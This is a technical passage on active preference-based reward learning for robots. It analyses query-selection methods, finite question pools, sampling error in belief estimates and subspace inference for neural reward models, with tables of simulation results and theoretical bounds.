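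They propose measuring the path error instead, which is how much worse the learned path is than the best path when the person's true weights judge both. To test the two measures, they generated 40 random users and 200 estimates for each, and moved the other car's starting position to create five new driving situations. Path error in the original situation correlated at 0.92 with path error in the new ones. For the weight error, a rescaled version of alignment, the correlation was 0.28. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 for path error and 0.27 for weight error.

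The weight error was still informative when very small, since estimates with an alignment above about 0.98 led to the best path in every test situation. But Wilde and colleagues point out that learners typically don't get the weights that accurate within a few questions.

### Asking about behaviour instead of weights

Wilde and colleagues also use regret to choose the questions. Their learner takes two weight vectors that are both plausible given the answers so far, and finds the best path for each. It then works out how bad each path would be if the other vector were true, adds the two regrets, and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both vectors. It scores many pairs this way and shows the person the two paths from the highest-scoring pair.

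In the plate example, this learner would never ask a question to separate (0.8, 0.6) from (1, 0), because both lead to movement A and the regret is zero. It would separate either of them from (0.6, 0.8) by showing A and B.

Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with Bıyık and colleagues' information-gain method on three simulated tasks, with ten questions per run and 200 runs for the two driving tasks. The simulated users answered with logistic noise.

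| Task | Path error with information gain | Path error with maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | Slightly lower in the last two rounds | Lower between questions 2 and 8 |
| Driving, with extra features | Median about 0.05 after ten questions, with little progress after the sixth | Mean and median close to 0 after eight |
| Mobile robot, 19 weights | Mean still about 0.15 when the median reached 0 after eight | Close to 0 in nearly all runs after five |

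In the first task, information gain learned the weights more accurately, but the two methods found about equally good paths. In the third, both methods learned the weights equally badly, yet maximum regret found much better paths. Its questions were also easier to answer. In the first task, the average probability of a correct answer was 0.94, compared with 0.84 for information gain. More reliable answers may therefore explain part of its advantage in driving, but they can't explain the result for the mobile robot, where the probability was 0.99 for both methods.

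Maximum regret is a heuristic without a convergence theorem, and it requires the best path for any weight vector the learner considers. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, see this as a practical obstacle and propose a more general method. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two reward functions behave. Ideally the learner would maximise the similarity between its estimate and the true reward, but it doesn't know the true reward. It therefore draws both w and w′ from its belief and looks for the question that will make them most similar on average after the answer. The score of a question is

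Σ over answers q of E[P(q | w)·P(q | w′)·f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

The learner can compute this from samples of its current belief, without drawing new ones for every possible answer.

Suppose the robot can only choose between movements A and B, and let f be 1 if w and w′ lead to the same choice and 0 if they don't. With a uniform belief over the full circle, two random vectors agree half the time. Asking the person to compare A with B raises the agreement to 1. A question whose boundary is at right angles to the A–B boundary also halves the circle, so it yields one bit of information too, but it leaves the agreement at 0.5. Information gain is the same for both questions, but the new score is higher for comparing A with B because the answer determines which movement the robot will choose.

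Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. One compares the answers that two reward functions predict, and another compares the probabilities they assign to a set of trajectories. The third uses EPIC distance, which ignores differences between reward functions that don't affect which policy is best. In each experiment the learner asked its questions in one domain and the researchers tested the reward in another:

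- *Synthetic data.* The reward had 15 features, and ten of them had a different distribution in the test domain.
- *Feeding a patient.* The learner asked about movements of one simulated robot arm to find out where the spoon should go, and the test used a different arm.
- *Writing quality.* The learner compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, and the test used a forum about philosophy.

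Every version Ellis and colleagues tested beat information gain on every measure they reported, but a version did not always do best on its own measure. In the writing task, the version based on predicted answers also did best on the measure based on trajectory probabilities, which they suggest may be due to choosing questions greedily.

The evidence is narrower than this suggests. Simulated users gave all of the answers, including those about the Reddit comments, and every test involved a change of domain, which information gain doesn't account for. The new method also optimises the same three measures used in the tests, and none of them is the reward a robot loses when it acts on what it has learned.

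Ellis and colleagues note that their method would inherit the 1 − 1/e guarantee if the expected similarity were adaptive submodular, but they don't show that any of their three versions meets this condition. Even a simple choice between A and B violates it. If the learner is 90% sure that the person prefers A, two random vectors agree 82% of the time, so comparing A with B can gain 0.18. If another answer reduces the learner's confidence to 50%, the same comparison can gain 0.5. A question can therefore become more valuable later, and the greedy proof holds only if that never happens.

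Targeting behaviour also requires the designer to know where the robot will act. In the mobile-robot task, each weight described one area of the building, and Wilde and colleagues found no correlation between path errors on different routes. A learner that ignores quietness because all movements in one kitchen are equally quiet may choose badly in another kitchen where they differ. If the designer can't say which kitchens the robot will work in, an accurate w is the safer target, because a robot with the exact w can choose the best movement in any of them.

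## Choosing from a finite pool of questions

The convergence theorem does not account for the error that comes from choosing questions from a finite pool. For each simulated task, Bıyık and Sadigh drew K = 500,000 pairs of trajectories at random, computed their feature differences once, and reused them at every step of every experiment. A larger K gives better questions, but computing time grows in proportion to K. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues used pools of the same size, made up of trajectories with random actions. They point out that a robot can learn what someone wants even from comparisons between two failed trajectories, as long as the questions cover the feature space well.

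To measure the loss from choosing questions from a finite pool, we have to let the best strategy use every possible question. If it had to use the same pool, the volume it removes, V*, would shrink too, and we would not see the loss.

### The price of a slightly worse question

Suppose that the best question in the pool always removes at least a share α of what the best possible question would remove. The proof showed that the best possible question closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to V*, so the learner's question closes at least α/k of it. After l questions, this gives

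V(l) ≥ [1 − exp(−αl/k)]·V*

The learner therefore needs k·ln(1/ε)/α questions. If the best strategy uses 20 questions, greedy selection reaches 95% of V* with 60 questions when α = 1, 67 when α = 0.9, and 120 when α = 0.5. Golovin and Krause prove the general version of this result: approximately greedy strategies have the same guarantees as approximately greedy algorithms for ordinary submodular problems.

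A fixed shortfall does more damage than a proportional one. If each question may remove up to g less than the best possible question, where g is a share of the initial volume, the shortfalls accumulate:

V(l) ≥ [1 − exp(−l/k)]·(V* − k·g)

With k = 20 and g = 0.01, the bound never rises above V* − 0.2, however many questions the learner asks. If the best strategy leaves a millionth of the volume, g would have to be about 1 in 20 million for the pool to add at most another millionth to that.

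In the circle example, neither formula describes a pool well, because α changes as the learner makes progress. Suppose the remaining arc has width β and the nearest boundary in the pool misses its middle by an angle η. The two parts of the arc then hold shares of ½ + η/β and ½ − η/β, so the question removes ½ − 2(η/β)² of the arc. A halving question removes ½, which means that

α = 1 − 4(η/β)²

With 1,000 random questions, the nearest boundary typically misses the middle of the arc by about 0.09°. This gives an α of 0.9997 for an arc of 11.25°, but only 0.93 for an arc of 0.7° and 0.74 for one of 0.35°. If the arc shrinks a little further, no boundary crosses it and α is zero.

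### How many questions cover the space

A designer who doesn't know which question will be best can play safe by including a near-copy of every possible question. Let a near-copy be a question whose feature difference ψ points within an angle η of the desired direction or of its opposite, since swapping the two options leaves the boundary where it was. With d features, the possible directions form a sphere, and one question covers at most a share (sin η)^(d−1) of it. To cover the whole sphere, the pool needs

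K ≥ (1/sin η)^(d−1)

Each extra feature multiplies this minimum by about 6 if η is 10° and by about 57 if η is 1°.

| Features | Smallest K for η = 10° | Smallest K for η = 1° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 58 |
| 4 | 191 | 188,000 |
| 6 | 6,300 | 618 million |
| 10 | 7 million | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

Even these numbers assume perfect spacing. A random pool needs more questions because random directions leave gaps.

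How small η must be for a given α depends on the score. Suppose that two weight vectors are equally probable, answers follow the logistic model, and the learner uses information gain. Among questions with ψ of the same length, the best one points along the difference between the two vectors. When the margins are small, a question at an angle η to that direction provides about cos²η as much information, so a share α requires sin η to be at most √(1 − α). If the difference between the vectors could point in any direction, K must be at least (1 − α)^(−(d−1)/2). For α = 0.9, this is at least 100 questions with five features, 1,000 with seven, and 10 million with the 15 features in Ellis and colleagues' synthetic data.

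Volume removal, the score in the convergence theorem, requires much less of the pool when answers are free of error. A boundary through the middle of a round belief halves it at any angle, so the learner doesn't need a near-copy of one particular question. Suppose there are six features, the belief has shrunk to a round patch with a radius of 1°, and the pool's feature differences point evenly in all directions. About 3% of the boundaries then cross the patch, so a pool of 500,000 questions would contain about 15,000 useful ones. The pool would need 618 million questions to have a match within 1° for every possible question.

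Real pools are probably less even than this. Random controls tend to produce many ordinary movements and few extreme ones, so some directions of ψ may be rare, and searching for them at random is slow. Two trajectories in the driving task together have 20 control values. Even splitting each value's range into two halves gives about a million combinations, twice the size of the pool.

### Where the pool runs out

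Even if the person answers every question in the pool without error, the answers can only narrow w to a region. Each question's boundary crosses the circle at two opposite points, so 1,000 random questions divide it into 2,000 arcs. The learner reaches a single arc after about 11 answers that each halve the remaining possibilities, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, and no question in the pool separates the directions within that arc.

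The arcs are 0.18° wide on average, but the true direction is more likely to lie in a wide arc than in a narrow one, so the final arc averages 0.36°. That is a thousandth of the circle, whereas 20 halving questions from the continuous space would leave a millionth. Measured by volume removed, the difference is only between 99.9% and 99.9999%, which barely matters to a guarantee of 95% of V*.

With more features, the boundaries divide the space into cells instead of arcs. To count the cells, take one boundary and a flat slice of the space parallel to it. The slice has d − 1 dimensions, and the other K − 1 boundaries cut across it without all meeting at one point. A classical formula, which Nowak (2009) cites in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives the number of pieces in the slice. The other side of the first boundary is a mirror image, so the total number of cells is

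2·[C(K−1, 0) + C(K−1, 1) + … + C(K−1, d−1)]

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The formula assumes that the boundaries have no special alignment, and it gives 2K when d = 2.

| Features | Cells, K = 1,000 | Halvings to reach one cell | Cells, K = 500,000 | Halvings to reach one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 11 | 1 million | 20 |
| 3 | 999,002 | 20 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 38 |
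| 4 | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 28 | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 55 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 89 |

Adding features increases the number of useful questions the learner can ask before the pool runs out, but only because there are more dimensions to narrow down. With 500,000 well-spread questions about either two or four features, an average cell, if it were round, would be less than a thousandth of a degree across, which is more precision in w than any robot needs. A short handwritten list can be too small. Fifty random questions about two features leave an arc of about 7°, however well the learner chooses among them.

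### How noise can reveal more

Two weight vectors in the same cell imply the same error-free answer to every question in the pool, but under the logistic model they imply different probabilities for those answers, which the learner can use to tell the vectors apart.

Suppose the pool contains only two questions, with ψ = (1, 0) and ψ = (0, 1). From error-free answers, the learner can tell only which quarter of the circle w is in. Under the logistic model, a person with w = (0.64, 0.77) answers A to the first question 65% of the time and to the second 68% of the time. For someone with w = (0.94, 0.34), in the same quarter, the probabilities are 72% and 58%. If the learner repeats a question often enough, the share of A answers approaches the true probability P, and the margin is ln(P/(1 − P)). The two margins determine w, including its length. With d features, the learner needs d questions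 whose feature differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

This is a slow way to learn. After 1,000 answers to each of the two questions, the typical error in the direction of w is still about 4°, whereas five error-free halving questions from the continuous space guarantee an error of at most 5.6°.

It also works only if the noise model is right. A person who never errs would answer A to both questions every time, so repeating them would not narrow the quarter. Nor would it help with someone who repeats the same error whenever a question comes up again.

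### Pools without good splits

A pool with many cells can still be a bad one, because it may contain no question that splits the remaining belief evenly. Suppose there are three features, and the learner has narrowed w to 16 equally likely directions arranged in a ring on the sphere. The pool has 16 questions, each of which separates one direction from the other 15. A designer might write such a pool by testing for one unusual taste at a time.

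Most answers then rule out only one direction. Planning ahead doesn't help, because all 16 questions are equally good. Greedy selection therefore matches the best strategy for this pool, as the theorem allows, but even the best strategy needs 8.4 questions on average and 15 in the worst case. Four would be enough if the learner could also ask questions that cut the ring in half.

Nowak studies this problem for generalised binary search, which always asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. With error-free answers and equally likely candidates, this is greedy volume removal. He notes that several researchers, including Dasgupta in work on active learning, independently showed that the greedy method needs at most about log N times as many questions as the best method, where N is the number of candidates. But in some cases even the best method needs a number of questions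 proportional to N. In his example, which resembles the ring, each candidate implies a positive answer only inside its own small interval.

Nowak gives two conditions that rule out such cases. The first requires some mix of questions to which every candidate gives both answers reasonably often. Preference questions always meet this condition because the learner can swap the two options, and every candidate then answers A to one version and B to the other.

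The second condition is that the questions are connected by small steps. Nowak calls a set of questions k-neighbourly if any question in it can be reached from any other through a series of questions in the set, with at most k candidates changing their answer at each step. (This k is unrelated to the number of questions the best strategy asks.) If most of the remaining candidates answer A to some question, then most answer B when its options are swapped. Somewhere in the series between these two questions, the majority must change from A to B, and since at most k candidates switch at each step, the split there is nearly even.

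If the learner can use every direction of ψ, it can turn ψ gradually until it points the opposite way, and the candidates' answers switch one at a time. So k is 1, and by Nowak's theorem the greedy method needs at most log N/log(3/2) questions, rounded up, whatever the number of features. For N = 2²⁰ candidates, this bound is 35 questions, compared with about 575 under Golovin and Krause's worst-case bound, which must also hold for bad pools.

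In a finite pool, the chain may break. In the ring, k is 14 because the pool has questions to which one candidate answers A and questions to which 15 do, but none in between. Nowak's bound is then 43 questions, which is useless because 15 are always enough.

A pool is certain to have k = 1 if it includes a question from every region of question space where each candidate's answer stays the same. The formula for the number of cells also gives the number of regions, with N in place of K. For 1,000 candidates and four features there are 332 million regions, so a pool of 500,000 questions can't include one from each. Such a pool may still form a good chain with a slightly larger k, but the bound rises quickly with k. For 1,000 candidates, the bound is 18 questions when k = 1 and 80 when k = 10. Nowak shows that a computer can check the condition for a given pool in polynomial time.

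Comparisons do avoid one of Nowak's bad cases, where the number of questions needed can grow in proportion to 2^d because the boundaries need not pass through the origin and the questions must lie inside a cube. A question such as "Is this movement good enough?" could lead to this problem, since the answer depends on an unknown threshold as well as on w. In a comparison, any such threshold cancels out.

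The good splits come from the assumption that a few features determine the reward. Melo and Lopes make no such assumption in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner asks an expert for the right action in a chosen state and infers the reward from the answers. If the set of candidates is 1-neighbourly, the probability that the learner picks the wrong one after t questions is at most N(1 − λ)^t, where λ is a positive constant that depends on the noise and on how balanced the questions are.

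But if the reward can be any function of the state, any combination of actions can be optimal. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, policies, and knowing the right action in one state doesn't help the learner infer the right action in another. The neighbourly condition fails, and the learner has to ask about every state, so choosing the order of the questions gains almost nothing. Melo and Lopes avoided this in their experiments by giving the learner only 500 candidate rewards, one of which was always the true one.

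### Ranking a fixed set of options

If the robot can make only n different movements and the pool includes all n(n−1)/2 pairs, every weight vector in a cell ranks the movements in the same order. The learner can stop once it has narrowed w down to one cell, because a more accurate estimate would not change what the robot does.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) works out how many questions this takes. It represents each object by a known point in d dimensions and assumes that the person ranks objects by their distance from an unknown ideal point. Rewards of the form w·Φ are a special case. With n objects, there are roughly n^(2d)/(2^d·d!) possible rankings, far fewer than the n! possible without the geometry. For 100 objects in three dimensions, there are about 2 × 10¹⁰, so any method needs at least about 34 error-free answers on average if all rankings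 are equally likely.

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the objects in random order and compares each new one with those it has already ranked, asking the person only when earlier answers leave the result open. It doesn't search for the best question. By the time it reaches the j-th object, the remaining cell is usually so small that a given comparison has only about a 1/j² chance of being open. There are j − 1 such comparisons, so the expected number of questions for that object is of the order of 1/j, and the total over all n objects grows like log n. They prove that the average total, including the effect of the dimension d, is at most a constant times d·log n.

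Choosing comparisons at random requires far more of them. To determine the ranking, the learner needs the answers for all the boundaries around the final cell, of which there are at least d. If it asks about a random share s of all the pairs, the chance of including d particular ones is about s^d. With 100 objects in three dimensions, even a 50% chance of learning the full ranking requires about 79% of the 4,950 comparisons, or roughly 3,900.

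The result for the active algorithm is an average over equally likely rankings, and the worst case is much worse. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the objects produce a cell with n − 1 sides, and confirming that the ideal point lies inside it takes at least n − 1 questions. The same problem arises in the ring. Jamieson and Nowak analyse the average because they consider such arrangements atypical.

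### Searching the continuous space instead

A learner can avoid the limits of a pool by optimising the two trajectories directly, as Sadigh and colleagues did. Bıyık and Sadigh compared this continuous search with their pools in the 2018 simulations. The search produced one question at a time, whereas the learners with a pool chose ten at once. The table gives the average time per question, using top-ten selection for the pool. The last column estimates the time per question if the learner chose only one from the pool at each step. It is ten times the previous column, because the learner would have to draw new samples of w and score the whole pool for every question instead of once every ten.

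| Task | Continuous search | Pool, batches of ten | Pool, one at a time (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 s | 5.4 s | 54 s |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 177 s | 4.1 s | 41 s |
| Mountain Car (driving up a hill) | 96 s | 3.8 s | 38 s |
| Swimmer (a swimming robot) | 189 s | 3.8 s | 38 s |
| Tosser (throwing an object into a basket) | 149 s | 4.1 s | 41 s |

The pool learners were 15 to 50 times as fast, but by this estimate most of that advantage comes from batching. The pool itself would make the learner only about 1.5 to 5 times as fast. The comparison also leaves out the time to create the pool, which Bıyık and Sadigh created in advance. They acknowledge that this could bias the times, but note that several computers can share the work.

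Biyik and colleagues later measured 36 to 146 seconds per question for the continuous search and about 3 seconds for batches from a pool. They had to shorten the tasks to keep the search manageable, because each time step adds more numbers to optimise. The search was too slow to use for a simulated Fetch robot, which has an arm to control.

The extra time didn't always produce better questions. The continuous method learned the weights better than every batch method in Bıyık and Sadigh's simplest task, where the control inputs were the features themselves, which made the score easy to maximize. But it did poorly in Lunar Lander and Tosser, and Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the search stopped at a low local maximum of the score. In terms of the bound, the search also achieves some share α of the best possible removal, but nobody knows how small α may be. A pool avoids this problem because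 the learner scores every question in it.

These experiments can't show exactly how much the search error hurt learning, because the two methods differ in batching as well as in where the questions come from. But batching should have put the pool learners at a disadvantage, since they updated their beliefs only after every ten answers. They still learned better in two tasks, so the search error in those tasks was probably large.

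A fairer test would have both learners ask one question at a time. Biyik and colleagues did not run it because they considered scoring the whole pool for every question too slow. They expect a learner choosing single questions from the pool to beat their best batch method, but warn that restricting it to a pool could reduce its performance. One compromise is to score the pool first and start the continuous search from the highest-scoring question. If the search accepts only changes that raise the score, the result can't score lower than that question.

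## Estimating the belief from a finite number of samples

The convergence theorem also does not account for error in the questions' scores. An exact score requires an average over the whole belief, and that average has no simple formula. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore estimate it by averaging over M = 1,000 weight vectors drawn from the belief, and Biyik and colleagues used the same number in 2024.

The vectors come from a Markov chain, a kind of random walk. Each step starts at the current position w and picks a random nearby point w′. If the belief's density p is higher at w′, the walk moves there. If not, it moves with probability p(w′)/p(w) and otherwise stays at w. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. Both papers use adaptive Metropolis, a version that also adjusts its steps to the shape of the region already visited.

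The learner's estimate of p̄, the predicted probability of answer A, is then

p̂ = [P(A | w₁) + … + P(A | w_M)] / M

The estimated volume-removal score is min(p̂, 1 − p̂).

### How far off the estimates can be

Suppose for now that the M vectors are independent. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value:

Pr(|p̂ − p̄| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2Mt²)

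With M = 1,000, the estimate for any one question is within 0.043 of the truth with 95% confidence. But the learner compares K questions, and one bad estimate can change which of them comes out on top. The chance that at least one estimate is off by t or more is at most K times the chance for a single question, which is called a union bound. Setting 2K·exp(−2Mt²) equal to δ, the risk we accept, gives

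t = √[ln(2K/δ) / (2M)]

For K = 500,000, M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, t is 0.092. The error in a score is at most the error in p̂, so every score is within about 0.09 of its true value. The largest possible score is 0.5. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so the learner needs about 84,000 independent samples to reduce it to 0.01.

The size of the pool matters much less. A pool of five million questions would raise t only from 0.092 to 0.098.

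The bound is also conservative. If w and ψ each have length at most 1, P(A | w) lies between 0.27 and 0.73 under the logistic model. The averaged values then span 0.46 instead of 1, and the error bound falls in proportion, to 0.042.

### What the error costs a greedy learner

If every question's estimated score is within t of its true score, the question with the highest estimated score is at most 2t worse than the best one. Its estimate can be too high by at most t, and the best question's estimate can be too low by at most t.

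With t = 0.092 this allows a loss of 0.18 out of 0.5, which sounds serious. But suppose the pool contains a question that halves the belief. The chosen question then has a p̄ between 0.32 and 0.68. Its expected removal, 2p̄(1 − p̄), is at least 0.43 of the current mass, compared with 0.5 for the halving question. The loss is small because the removal hardly changes near its peak. The learner achieves a share α of the best removal, where

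α ≥ 1 − 16t²

The number of questions grows by a factor of 1/α under the bound for approximately greedy selection. The table shows this increase for a case where the best strategy uses 20 questions and greedy selection must reach 95% of that strategy's volume. With exact scores, greedy selection takes 60 questions to do so.

| Samples M | Largest error t | Share α | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
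| 200 | 0.205 | 0.33 | 183 |
| 500 | 0.130 | 0.73 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.87 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 0.029 | 0.99 | 61 |
| 84,000 | 0.010 | 0.998 | 60 |

These figures give 95% confidence at each step. For 95% confidence over all steps together, the figure in the third row rises to about 72 questions. So 1,000 independent samples are enough to keep most of the guarantee, if a halving question is always available.

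This works because the learner draws new samples after every update, so the error is a share of the current belief and shrinks with it. If the learner drew 1,000 vectors only at the start and discarded those that contradicted an answer, ten error-free answers that each halved the belief would leave about one vector. Every further question would then appear worthless.

The guarantee may no longer hold if the pool has no halving question. If the best question has a score below 0.18, underestimating its score by 0.09 and overestimating a worthless question's score by 0.09 could make the two look equally good. Samples can also miss rare weight vectors. If a vector has a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples all miss it, and a question that tests only for that vector then gets a score of zero.

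Information gain is much smaller. With two features, a uniform belief over vectors of length at most 1, and ψ of length 1, even the first question yields only about 0.04 bits. Once the belief has narrowed and margins are typically about 0.1, a near-tie yields about 0.002 bits. If we know only that P(A | w) lies between 0.27 and 0.73, Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound still allows an error of about 0.015 bits in the subtracted term, the average of h(P(A | w)).

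The learner uses the same samples for both terms, so most of the error cancels. When margins are small, the information gain of a near-tie is proportional to the variance of the margin across the belief. With 1,000 samples, the typical error in a variance is about 3 to 5% of its value, however small that value is. The learner therefore can't reliably rank two questions whose information gains differ by less than a few per cent, but it loses no more than that by choosing the worse one.

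### Why the winning question looks better than it is

Each estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest estimate in a large pool is usually too high. A question can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high.

Suppose answers are error-free, one question has a true score of 0.35, and 1,000 others have 0.30. With 1,000 samples, each estimate has a typical error of about 0.015. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 1,000 weaker estimates averages 0.347, so the learner chooses a weaker question about four times in ten. It then expects to remove at least 35% of the belief but is guaranteed to remove only 30%. In a real pool, similar questions have similar errors because they share the same samples, so the effect is smaller than it would be with independent errors.

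The bias matters most if the learner uses the winning score to decide when to stop, because the learner will overestimate how much it can learn from the next question and ask too many questions.

One remedy is to rescore the 200 highest-scoring questions with new samples. A union bound over 200 questions requires 45,000 samples for an error of 0.01, or 9 million evaluations of the answer model. Scoring the entire pool to the same accuracy takes 42 billion. Biyik and colleagues already make a shortlist of 200, but they choose the batch using the same samples that produced the shortlist, so the bias remains. Rescoring also can't recover a good question that missed the shortlist.

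### Samples from a slow random walk

Successive positions of a Markov chain are not independent, because each is a short step from the last or the same point again. If the correlation between positions falls by a constant factor ρ with each step, M positions are worth about

M·(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent samples. With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 positions are worth only 53. Putting 53 into the formula for t gives an error of 0.40, which is useless when the largest score is 0.5. An error of 0.01 would take 1.6 million positions instead of 84,000. Keeping only every fiftieth position makes the retained samples almost independent, but the walk must then take 50 steps for each one.

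The walk must also run long enough that its samples no longer depend on where it started. If the belief has two separate peaks, a walk that starts near one may not reach the other for a very long time. More samples from the same peak then make the estimates look more stable without making them more accurate.

The logistic model rules out separate peaks when the reward is linear in w. The second derivative of ln P(A | w) with respect to the margin is −P(1 − P), which is never positive, so the likelihood is log-concave. Each new answer adds another concave term to the logarithm of the belief. A uniform belief over vectors of length at most 1 is also log-concave, so the belief stays log-concave after any set of answers. It therefore has no separate peaks, even without the approximation that Biyik and colleagues use to speed up sampling.

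Suitable random walks can sample from a log-concave distribution in a number of steps that provably grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions d. There is a sharper bound for the basic Metropolis walk when the distribution is also smooth: with a well-chosen step size, it needs at most on the order of d·κ steps per independent sample. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the log-density. It is large for long, thin beliefs, the ones for which a small volume is misleading.

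Noisy answers limit κ. Suppose the initial belief is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and no ψ is longer than 1. The initial belief contributes a curvature of 1 everywhere, and each answer adds at most ¼, the largest possible value of P(1 − P). After n answers,

κ ≤ 1 + n/4

So after 60 answers κ is at most 16, and with five features d·κ is at most 80. The theory doesn't specify a constant factor that depends on the walk, but a linear reward with a few features is clearly an easy case. With error-free answers there is no such limit, and the belief can become as thin as a slice of the sphere.

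Adaptive Metropolis is harder to analyse because it changes how it chooses its steps while it runs. The known proof for a bounded region shows that the algorithm's averages converge to the right values, but doesn't establish how many steps that takes. The 1,000 samples in the robotics experiments therefore have no proven error bound, even though the belief has a favourable shape.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

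Computer scientists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which an algorithm chooses k items to maximise a submodular function but is given only inexact values of it. Their theorems show which kinds of error are dangerous, but they don't transfer directly to preference learning because they concern fixed sets instead of adaptive strategies.

Errors are easiest to handle when they are independent across evaluations and zero on average. *Noisy Submodular Maximization via Adaptive Sampling* (Singla, Tschiatschek and Krause, 2015) studies how to choose k images that summarise a large collection, using people's noisy ratings or comparisons. It proves that if each greedy step picks an item within ε/k of the best, the final set has at least (1 − 1/e) times the optimal value, minus ε.

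For volume removal with k = 20 and ε = 0.05, each question may lose only 0.0025 of the initial volume. Hoeffding's inequality would then require several million samples. The earlier calculation needed only 1,000 because it measured the loss as a share of the current belief and assumed a halving question.

An algorithm can also save samples by taking extra ones only where the choice is unclear. But if two items are almost equally good, finding out which is better takes a very large number of samples, even though either would do. Singla and colleagues avoid this by looking for a small group of good items that is clearly separated from the rest and picking one at random from that group. The algorithm in *A Threshold Greedy Algorithm for Noisy Submodular Maximization* (2023) takes samples only until it is clear whether an item's value is approximately above or below a threshold.

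Averaging repeated evaluations of the same set doesn't help if the error is the same every time. Hassidim and Singer (2016), in *Submodular Optimization under Noise*, consider a fixed random error for each set, independent of the errors for other sets. Ordinary greedy selection can fail here, even if the errors are small. Their algorithm instead averages the values of many related sets to reduce the errors. For k greater than 2, it comes arbitrarily close to the usual 1 − 1/e guarantee when the number of items is large enough. But if an adversary can choose the errors, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant share of the optimum, no matter how small the permitted percentage error is.

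Horel and Singer (2024), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, work out how small the adversary's errors must be. If every set's value is within a fraction δ/k of the truth, greedy selection still achieves at least 1 − 1/e − 16δ of the optimum. Their exact formula gives the following guarantees for k = 20:

| Largest error in any set's value | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|
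| None | 64% |
| 0.1% | 62% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 10% | 9% |

They also prove that once the error is slightly larger than 1/√n, where n is the number of items, no algorithm can guarantee a constant share without exponentially many evaluations. For a pool of 500,000 questions, 1/√n is 0.14%, but the theorem describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't set an exact limit for any one pool.

Such small errors do so much damage because they are proportional to the value of the whole set. In an example adapted from Horel and Singer, 50 items are worth 2 each, many others are worth 1, and the rest are worth almost nothing. Greedy selection takes the 50 best items first, for a total of 100. Adding an item worth 1 would bring the total to 101, but an error of 1% can make it look like 100. The algorithm may therefore fill the rest of its budget with nearly worthless items. With a budget of 1,000 items,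 it would then reach a total of about 100, when 1,050 was possible.

A preference learner that draws new samples after each answer avoids this problem, because it estimates the next removal directly instead of subtracting one large total from another. Running the walk for longer also averages out its sampling error. But drawing more samples doesn't reduce errors from a walk stuck at one peak or from an approximate belief. Hassidim and Singer's smoothing wouldn't reliably remove these errors either, because similar questions would share them.

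### Reward models with thousands of weights

Approximate beliefs are unavoidable when the reward is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which have 4,096 weights between those layers alone. The answers still follow the logistic model, but the margin is no longer linear in the weights, so the belief need not be log-concave. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives different weights but the same reward, so the belief can have many equally high peaks.

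The convergence theorem allows a belief of any shape, but it also requires accurate scores, and nobody can compute those for a neural network.

A common substitute is an ensemble, a handful of networks trained on the same answers from different starting weights. The learner treats them as samples from the belief and looks for questions on which they disagree. Training takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use only five networks. For the pool of 150,000 questions in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, Hoeffding's inequality then gives an error bound above 1, which is too large to constrain a probability. Training more networks doesn't necessarily bring the ensemble closer to the true belief, because the training procedure isn't designed to sample from it.

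Zhou and Biyik instead confine the belief to 200 dimensions. They train the network on eight initial answers, record its weights at 200 points during training, and find the main directions in which the weights vary. Every candidate network is θ* + Az, where θ* is the trained network, A contains the 200 directions, and z is the unknown vector. The belief over z is Gaussian, and an extended Kalman filter updates it after each answer, using a linear approximation of the answer model near the current mean.

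The learner can draw independent samples directly from a Gaussian without a Markov chain. Zhou and Biyik use M = 100 samples. For their pool, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of t = 0.28, which is still large for a score of at most 0.5. The samples also vary in at most 99 of the 200 dimensions. For small margins, the typical error in a question's information gain is about 14% with 100 samples, compared with 71% with five samples from the same Gaussian.

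More samples reduce these errors but not the errors in the Gaussian itself. For example, the filter assumes that every answer has a noise variance of 0.07. Under the logistic model the variance is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for a near-tie, so the filter treats near-tie answers as more reliable than they are. It also widens the belief slightly before each update to avoid overfitting. This breaks the argument for diminishing returns, which requires that probability mass never return once an answer has removed it.

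The method nevertheless did well in simulation. Zhou and Biyik tested it on 12 control tasks, with 60 questions per run and 12 runs per task. With active questions, it learned significantly faster than an ensemble of five and took about a fifth of the computing time. But active questions gave it an average advantage of only 0.01 over random ones on their measure of learning speed, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). For the ensemble, the advantage was 0.12. The average differences imply that the subspace method with random questions beat the ensemble with active ones, so a better approximation of the belief mattered more than the choice of questions.

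Zhou and Biyik also varied the number of samples, with three runs per setting. The table shows the final log-likelihood on test questions, where values closer to zero are better.

| Samples or networks M | Subspace method | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.220 | −0.518 |
| 30 | −0.267 | −0.462 |
| 100 | −0.255 | −0.308 |
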